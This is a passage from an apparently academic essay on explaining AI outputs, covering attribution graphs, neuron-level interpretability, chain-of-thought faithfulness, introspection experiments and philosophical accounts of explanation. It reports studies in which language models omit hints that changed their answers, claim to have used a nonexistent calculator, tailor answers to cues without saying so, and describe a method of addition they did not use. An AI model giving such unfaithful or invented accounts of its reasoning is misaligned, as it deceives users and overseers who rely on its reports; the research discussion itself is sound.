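4. They removed the parts of the graph with little influence on the output and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

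In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut contributed to the answer alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to match the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

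The most informative experiment resembles the patch on the loan network. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of California. In terms of causal abstraction, the experiment changed the internal features that match the state variable in the algorithm "find the state, then find its capital".

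Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into this mechanism.

Like MYCIN's history tree, an attribution graph traces a single run of a system. A joint report on Neuronpedia by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations describes such graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how it stores facts about places. Unlike MYCIN's tree, the graph is post hoc, because researchers build it with a second model and choose the labels themselves.

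### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that a model can reason in two steps internally, but we can infer little from it about how often models do so.

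One reason for the failures is attention. The method takes as given how much each position draws on the others, so the graph shows what information moved but not why. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. When the model correctly picked option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph did not show how it had recognised 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention.

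Error nodes are another gap. They affect later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace them back further. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not find out where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features, although an output can depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it cannot answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, researchers may need to know what kept those features off. Similarly, the loan network refuses applicant 000 because both hidden units are 0, so a graph of active units would show nothing between the application and the refusal.

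For a single prompt, the error nodes make the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly, but the mechanisms may still differ. Without these corrections, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so the figure might be higher for ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues also altered the small model and its corrected replacement in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

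### Neurons or learned features

Researchers moved from neurons to features, even though features belong to a second model and neurons would be simpler to use, because many neurons seemed *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can understand the mechanism, and learned features are an attempt to do so.

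Nick Cammarata, who worked on some of the early studies, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two "poles". It estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

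Cammarata thinks many apparently unrelated responses grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to the essay, the 90 per cent figure depends on how far one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. A stricter count of the same neurons could give a lower figure.

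*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, reports experiments on a related model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the studied neuron activations to zero increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were right 95 per cent of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

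Anthropic published related evidence in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The topics have little to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap answer three objections:

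- *A neuron mixes unrelated concepts.* They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.
- *The way a model represents a concept changes between layers.* A neuron's contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- *Facts are spread over many neurons.* It did usually take changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

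The first figure concerns a neuron's contribution on one occasion, so the same neuron could still do different things in different texts. The results also depend on the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that noise can distort the J-lens and describes an improved version.

Explanations based on features usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how far one moves along it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even perfect features would not let anyone read off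 how a network works, because strong weights can connect features that never interact on real text. A connection may therefore suggest a role that it doesn't have.

Each side may be right about part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

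Williams and colleagues question whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Researchers who train a larger set of features often find that one feature has split into several narrower ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "during" and found no single feature that was active for all of them. Such splitting looks like a defect if the network has one true set of features, but on the pluralist view of Williams and colleagues, a broad feature and its narrower parts may suit different purposes, just as a biologist may study either an organ or its cells.

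The Dallas case suggests that the choice may sometimes matter little. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated it with neurons in Llama 3.1. They again found an intermediate step for the state, and altering it changed the answer. Their explanation needed no replacement model and so had no error nodes, which is an advantage for faithfulness. Neurons also seem useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons can be used to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

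### Can a mechanism be too large to understand?

An account of a mechanism could be entirely correct and still be too large for anyone to use. Attribution graphs partly support Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compact descriptions. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links before simplification. Afterwards it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and Ameisen and colleagues say that understanding one takes considerable time and effort.

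Switching to neurons doesn't remove the difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger models have so many more neurons.

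One reply is that answering a question about an output rarely requires all of that. Arora and colleagues looked for the *circuit*, or small part of the network, that makes a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers", the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They kept the neurons that seemed to matter most and replaced the activations of the others with averages. Keeping only about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference, and ablating just those neurons removed nearly all of it.

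The two counts differ so much because they correspond to different questions. The 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything about the model's predictions, while the 200 explain why the model preferred one form of a verb to another, but not why it expected a verb at all. Mechanistic explanations, like everyday ones, can therefore be much shorter when the question has a definite foil.

Another reply is that people can choose how much detail they want. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues simplified the graph to different degrees and scored how much of the influence on the output it still accounted for:

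| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is easy to read but leaves out much of what the output depended on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs far more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

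Software can also do much of the reading. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe the neurons, then tested the descriptions by ablating a neuron and replacing its activations with ones simulated from its description. For strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do.

All these replies assume there is something simpler to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. They also allow that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of unreliable rules of thumb. If a lender's network had memorised thousands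 of past decisions instead of learning a pattern, a full account of its mechanism might be almost as long as the list of decisions.

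## The model's own account of its reasons

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, as they would ask a person, without tracing links between features. Suppose the lender replaces its network with a language model that makes the same eight decisions. Applicant 000 asks why it refused the loan, and the model replies that the applicant has no steady income. If the applicant then mentions a neighbour who got a loan despite high debt, the model can take that into account, whereas a saliency map can't answer follow-up questions.

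A language model may write out reasoning before its answer (a *chain of thought*) or explain an answer when asked about it (a *self-explanation*). The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An answer can therefore depend on the chain of thought before it, but not on a self-explanation given afterward, which can only be a report.

The model's explanation might still be an informed report. As the model writes the explanation, its attention layers can use values the network computed while producing the answer, and someone who has only the text cannot see those values.

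### When an answer depends on the written steps

The case for treating a chain of thought as an explanation is strongest when the model could not have reached the answer without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take before it produces a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there, like a person doing long multiplication on paper. The chain of thought is then part of the calculation, and people can read it.

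Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how often a model's answers depend on the steps it writes. They took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters.

| Problems | Correct without tampering | Wrong after a planted mistake |
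|---|---|---|
| school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had altered numbers in the school problems and statements in the others, so they also tested the reverse. Altered statements in school problems led to wrong answers in only 6.5 per cent of cases, while altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems did so in 64.5 per cent. The difficulty of the problem evidently matters more than the type of mistake.

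A correct answer after a planted mistake is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the written step, or it may have used the text by detecting and correcting the mistake. Jia and Mu had an AI judge sort these cases, and the share in which it judged that the model had ignored the step ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

A step can also affect the answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas example examined several chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed that it did use the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

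The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. It wrote 0.8 only because the user had said 4, although 4 does follow from 0.8 in the written steps. When the researchers suggested other results, the reasoning ended at those instead.

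### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The user's 4 was a *hint*, a cue that can change a model's answer without being a good reason for it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. These features regularly changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

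In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. By Young's account, the rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

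Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. If it switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, which happened 10,276 times. A judge model found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and they also varied with the kind of hint:

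| What the hint said | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| the model had chosen this option before | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| data attached to the question lists it as correct | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

Acknowledgement rates from different studies are hard to compare. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference partly to using more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying Young's cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

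The final answer is much less informative than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two across 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The chain of thought alone acknowledged the hint in 55.4 per cent of cases, the final answer alone in 0.5 per cent, both in about a third, and neither in 11.8 per cent. People who see only the final answer would therefore usually not learn about the hint.

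Hints also seem to make a model's written steps matter less to its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a hint suggesting an answer switched a model's answer on 58 of 100 questions. Far fewer written steps affected the answer when the hint was present, even on the 37 questions where the model already preferred the suggested answer without the hint.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler influence on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models cues that revealed a user's preferences, for example that the user was liberal or conservative. The cues appeared in either the user's message or a software tool's output, such as a chain of emails. Roughly half of the answers followed the preference. The researchers counted a chain of thought as disclosing this influence only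 if it stated a decision to tailor the answer.

Every model more often followed the preference without mentioning it when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. Asking them to credit every source narrowed it in seven models and widened it in four. Gema and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Showing it the chain of thought as well as the answer helped slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but not measurably when the cue came from a tool. All 15 models tested for tailoring are open-weight, so the rates for the leading closed models may differ.

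### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Hint experiments can show that an account omits an influence. To check what the account does contain, researchers need to compare it with the computation, and the Anthropic researchers did this for a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. The attribution graph showed two routes running side by side:

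- One route estimated the size of the result. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other route found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this activated a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two routes together determine the answer. Neither route involves carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column.

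The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. Its response described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 9. This is a good justification, because anyone can use it to check that 95 is right. But this is the method taught in schools, and the graph shows a different one.

A graph can miss part of a computation, so it doesn't rule out that the model carried a digit. However, the researchers confirmed the role of the feature for 6 + 9 in another setting. The model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, and used this feature to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

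The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, which produced the two routes. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations written by people, who carry the 1. Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, trained on human explanations, would have the same fault.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

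One wrong explanation of a sum doesn't show how often self-explanations are wrong. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured their quality on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If the observer's accuracy is a without the explanation and b with it, the score is

(b − a) / (1 − a),

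the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers.

We can calculate this score for the language model that copies the loan network. Take the six applicants who differ from 000 in one or two answers. The lender refuses four of them. An observer who knows only that the lender refused 000 might predict refusal for all six and be right about four. If the model's explanation is the missing income, the observer will predict approval for everyone with a steady income and be right about five. The score is (5/6 − 4/6) / (1 − 4/6) = 1/2. If the model's explanation is high debt instead, the observer will be right about only three, and the score will be −1/2.

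Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other language models served as the observer. Every tested model's explanations helped the observer, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

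Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do, but weaker evidence about how the model does it. Someone who believed that Claude carries the 1 would correctly predict its answers to similar sums, so the false account of 36 + 59 could pass this test. The researchers also randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some explanations could have influenced the answers.

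### Noticing an inserted concept

If models have some access to their own internal states, they should be able to report a state that researchers have created. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models as follows:

1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The difference represents the concept of bread.
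2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern for bread to the model's activations in some trials, and add nothing in others.
4. Count a hit if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names it correctly.

The order in the last step matters because adding the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, and it could then infer the insertion from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 scored a hit in about 20 per cent of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an inserted concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean", and the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

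Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking the model for its reasons. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model tended to say it had intended the word. So its account depended on an earlier internal state as well as on the text. The result also resembles choice blindness, since the model accepted a word it had not chosen.

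Researchers have since repeated the insertion test on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests Gemma 3 before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and also with the internal direction behind refusals removed, on the theory that models learn to deny having thoughts. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked three small models which place it was, if any, a test where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

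| Source | Model | What counts as a hit | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | noticing and naming | about 20% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | noticing | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | the same, refusal direction removed | noticing | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | the same, before post-training | noticing | about 40% | 42.3% |
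| Zou and colleagues | three models | finding the place | 44–66% | 11–37% |

The model without post-training said yes about equally often whether or not there was anything to notice, so its hits are not evidence that it noticed anything. Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had performed well in a preliminary round, and hit rates would probably be lower for other concepts.

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises the objection that inserting a concept might just make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a tendency to say yes would not help a model pick the right place out of ten.

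Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more serious objection, that models may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt to be obsessed with some topic. Two open models that had done well on the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, the models still could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state is a form of introspection if the report depends on that state, so the disagreement is partly about what the word should mean.

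For explaining outputs, a model's ability to name its internal state matters more than its ability to notice it. An applicant needs to know whether the cause was debt or income, and being told that something in the model was unusual doesn't help. Models are also worse at naming states than at noticing them. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), open models often notice that a concept has been inserted but guess the wrong one. Their reports also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document in favour of introspection raised one model's false alarm rate to 97 per cent.

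### Models and stocking shoppers

These experiments follow the same logic as Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. Researchers introduce an influence, establish that it changed the outcome without relying on the subject's account, and check whether the subject reports it. Like the shoppers, models often give sensible reasons but omit the influence. The addition case also fits Nisbett and Wilson's diagnosis, because the model described how a person would plausibly add two numbers.

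Researchers can test a model again with a changed prompt and no memory of the first test, which they couldn't do with a shopper choosing stockings. This largely answers the complaint that each subject saw only one version. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A model that switched to the hinted option by chance would be right not to mention the hint, like a shopper who would have chosen the rightmost pair anyway. Running each question many times would show how often this happens.

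The likeness is weaker for what the subjects failed to report. The shoppers denied the influence even when asked about it, but in Young's experiment nobody asked the models about the hint, so a chain of thought counted as unfaithful if it left the hint out. The shoppers also seem not to have known about the influence, whereas models often mention a hint in the chain of thought and then omit it from the answer. Better access to internal states would not correct that omission, though different training might.

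In Mayne and colleagues' study, models' explanations of their own behaviour predicted it better than other models' explanations did. The models therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's strict test, which requires beating an outsider's guesses. They need not have observed their own computation to do so. Someone who knows they are impatient can explain why they left a queue better than a stranger could, even if they don't remember deciding to leave.

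## Whether an explanation must be true of the computation

Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 correctly predicts its answers to similar sums, although the model seems to have added in another way. Whether that description explains the answer 95 depends on whether an explanation must be true of the computation, a requirement philosophers call *factivity*. Hardly anyone thinks people can read a true and complete account of a large network, so the disagreement is about what to offer them instead.

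### Four models from the philosophy of science

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable. Philosophers of science have developed models of explanation since the 1940s, and the paper applies four of them to networks:

- A *deductive-nomological* explanation deduces an event from particular facts and at least one law. A steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract such metals and someone has brought a magnet close.
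- An *inductive-statistical* explanation uses a statistical law to show that the event was likely. A mutation in the gene BRCA1 raises the probability of breast cancer, which helps explain why a patient with the mutation has the disease.
- A *causal-mechanical* explanation traces the physical processes that led to the event and the points where they interacted. Two sound waves cancel out because they meet in opposite phase.
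- A *new mechanist* explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the event, without gaps, like a textbook diagram of how a cell makes protein.

Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. In a clinic, it agreed with experts in 90 per cent of cases. To explain one classification deductively, we would list every weight and input value, add the rule that the network picks the most probable class, and derive the result. The statistical explanation uses the training procedure and training images to explain why the network is usually right. The other two kinds of explanation describe signals passing between units and layers.

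All four can also be applied to the refusal of applicant 000, if we assume for the second that the eight kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Model | Explanation of the refusal |
|---|---|
| deductive-nomological | The network's eleven numbers and the applicant's three answers entail h1 + h2 = 0, which is below the threshold. |
| inductive-statistical | The lender refuses three-quarters of applicants with high debt. |
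| causal-mechanical | Three zeros enter the network, each hidden unit turns a total of −1 into 0, and the two zeros meet at the output. |
| new mechanist | h1 and h2 each detect a favourable pair of answers, neither finds one, and the output unit compares their sum with 1. |

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity never stops something from being an explanation. Suppose a deduction uses a law L, and we replace L with many smaller laws that together entail it. The conclusion still follows, so we still have a deductive explanation, though a less readable one. Similarly, a mechanism with a million parts is still a mechanism. Complexity does reduce understanding, which also depends on the audience. They use *interpretation* for the separate process of turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

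This makes explanations very easy to come by. Erasmus and colleagues accept that a deduction about why salt dissolves would still be an explanation, though a much worse one, if it included the irrelevant claim that someone had put a spell on the salt. A doctor who asks why the network called a scan dense would get millions of numbers, the kind of answer that Gilpin and colleagues considered complete but unreadable. The argument shows that a true explanation exists, but the doctor needs an interpretation, and it remains open how far an interpretation may depart from the truth.

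### Páez's reply

Erasmus and colleagues were partly answering Páez, who had argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the field should aim at understanding. Páez replied in *Axe the X in XAI* that their thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if the thesis means that someone can always give a true description of what produced the output. Páez objects to each of the four models.

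Carl Hempel's deductive model requires laws, and he insisted that a law is more than a list of particular facts. A network's weights are such a list, and Schuster and Boge also doubt that a network is a law. The weights do not seem to be a law, but general statements can follow from them. For example, "The lender refuses anyone without a steady income" covers every future applicant, and we can deduce the refusal of applicant 000 from it. This rule isn't a law of nature, since it holds only while the lender keeps this network.

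Páez's objection to the statistical model is stronger. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the network's accuracy, which is not what the doctor asked about. Knowing that a program usually recognises cats doesn't help explain why it labelled a particular photograph "cat".

On the two causal models, Páez holds that a network is a mathematical object, so talk of causes inside it is only an analogy. The chips that run it are physical, but different runs can use different physical parts. However, researchers who patch activations apply Woodward's test to a running network, and Páez himself considers Woodward's account a more natural fit for networks than the four models.

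Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings of the weights give equally good predictions. This objection applies to outsiders who have no access to the weights. In the loan network, swapping the roles of h1 and h2 would leave all eight decisions unchanged, so an outsider couldn't tell from the decisions alone which version the lender uses. The lender can check by reading the weights.

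Páez would replace "explainable AI" with "understandable AI" and measure understanding by what people can do. Someone understands the loan network if they can correctly predict its decisions about other applicants, repair it or exploit it. A simplified model that helps them do this need only be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He favours short rule lists and decision trees that approximate the whole network over saliency maps and single counterfactuals, which did little to help people predict a system's outputs in the user studies he cites.

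One of Páez's examples is a short list of rules that predicted strokes about as well as some more complicated models. The list made its own predictions from patient data and was not a simplification of another model, so it is better evidence for replacing complicated models than for approximating them.

### Brief explanations that predict

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that are easy to understand but incomplete, and sometimes unfaithful. He argues that a brief explanation that predicts the system's behaviour is often enough for a person to judge whether an automated decision was justified.

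One of Zerilli's arguments is that we ask no more of people. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, not what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli builds on Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Assuming that a chess program wants to win is a much easier way to predict its moves than calculating the flow of electrons. Similarly, knowing that the model in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment "believes that snow indicates a wolf" is enough to reject its classifications.

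We can check whether an explanation cites the right factors by using them to predict new outputs. If the predictions are accurate, that is evidence that those factors produced the original output. Zerilli suggests that these predictions should be at least as accurate as those we can make from the reasons human officials give.

"The lender considers people without a steady income a bad risk" does well on this test. Used as a rule, it gives the right decision for every kind of applicant except 100, so it is right for seven of the eight. But Nisbett and Bellows's experiment with the job applicant suggests that the human standard may be very low.

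An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while citing a factor the model doesn't use. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An explanation that cites race might predict the model's scores accurately. He calls this explanation misleading "in some measure" but still valuable, because it reflects a real pattern. A judge who relied on it to learn whether race was an input would get the wrong answer.

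Zerilli accepts that some cases, such as malfunctions and puzzling correlations, need deeper explanations. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovery among pneumonia patients. The likely reason is that hospitals treat patients with asthma more aggressively, so a doctor who knew only about the correlation might wrongly conclude that they need less care. A brief explanation that cites only the correlation is true of the model but omits how hospitals treat these patients.

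### Idealised models in science

Another defence of unfaithful explanations compares them with scientific models. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict truth. Scientists use *idealisations*, which are deliberate distortions. For example, physicists treat gas molecules as points that take up no space, and the resulting model helps explain why heating gas in a sealed container raises its pressure. On this view, LIME's linear formula is a model of the machine learning model, and the false numbers in it are no more objectionable than the false assumption that molecules have no volume.

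Some philosophers reply that the false parts of an idealised model only make it convenient, and that understanding comes from what the model gets right. On this view, LIME's formula for the loan network is useful because it correctly ranks income first, and it would be no worse if it also gave the right output for applicant 100. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a middle position, that an explanation must be both graspable and grounded in facts. Idealisation makes an explanation easier to grasp but less factual, and an account with too little of either quality is not an explanation.

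The comparison with physics is weak because physicists know roughly when the simple gas model fails, for instance at very high pressure, whereas someone who receives a LIME explanation usually does not know when it fails, unless the software also reports how well the formula fits. Sullivan therefore tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

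In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) thinks such compromises are unacceptable in areas like bail, parole and medicine. A *black box* is a model too complicated for people to follow or one that its owner keeps secret. Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is wrong in their case.

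Two models can reach the same outputs using different inputs, so even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that one model explains how the other computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts used to predict whether people would be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The case is much like Zerilli's example, but Rudin would not call the linear model an explanation and suggests the term "summaries of predictions" instead.

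The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a whole model, but an explanation of one output needn't be a copy. For example, "The lender refuses everyone without a steady income" is true without exception but incomplete, because it doesn't cover applicants who have one. Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can omit so much that they make no sense. In one example, the saliency maps for why a picture might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a transverse flute look essentially the same.

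Rudin's alternative is an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole computation. This avoids the need for a second model, which could misdescribe the first. What counts as simple depends on the field, but common examples are scores that add up a few factors and short lists of rules. The lender could replace its network with the one-sentence rule that matches all eight of its decisions.

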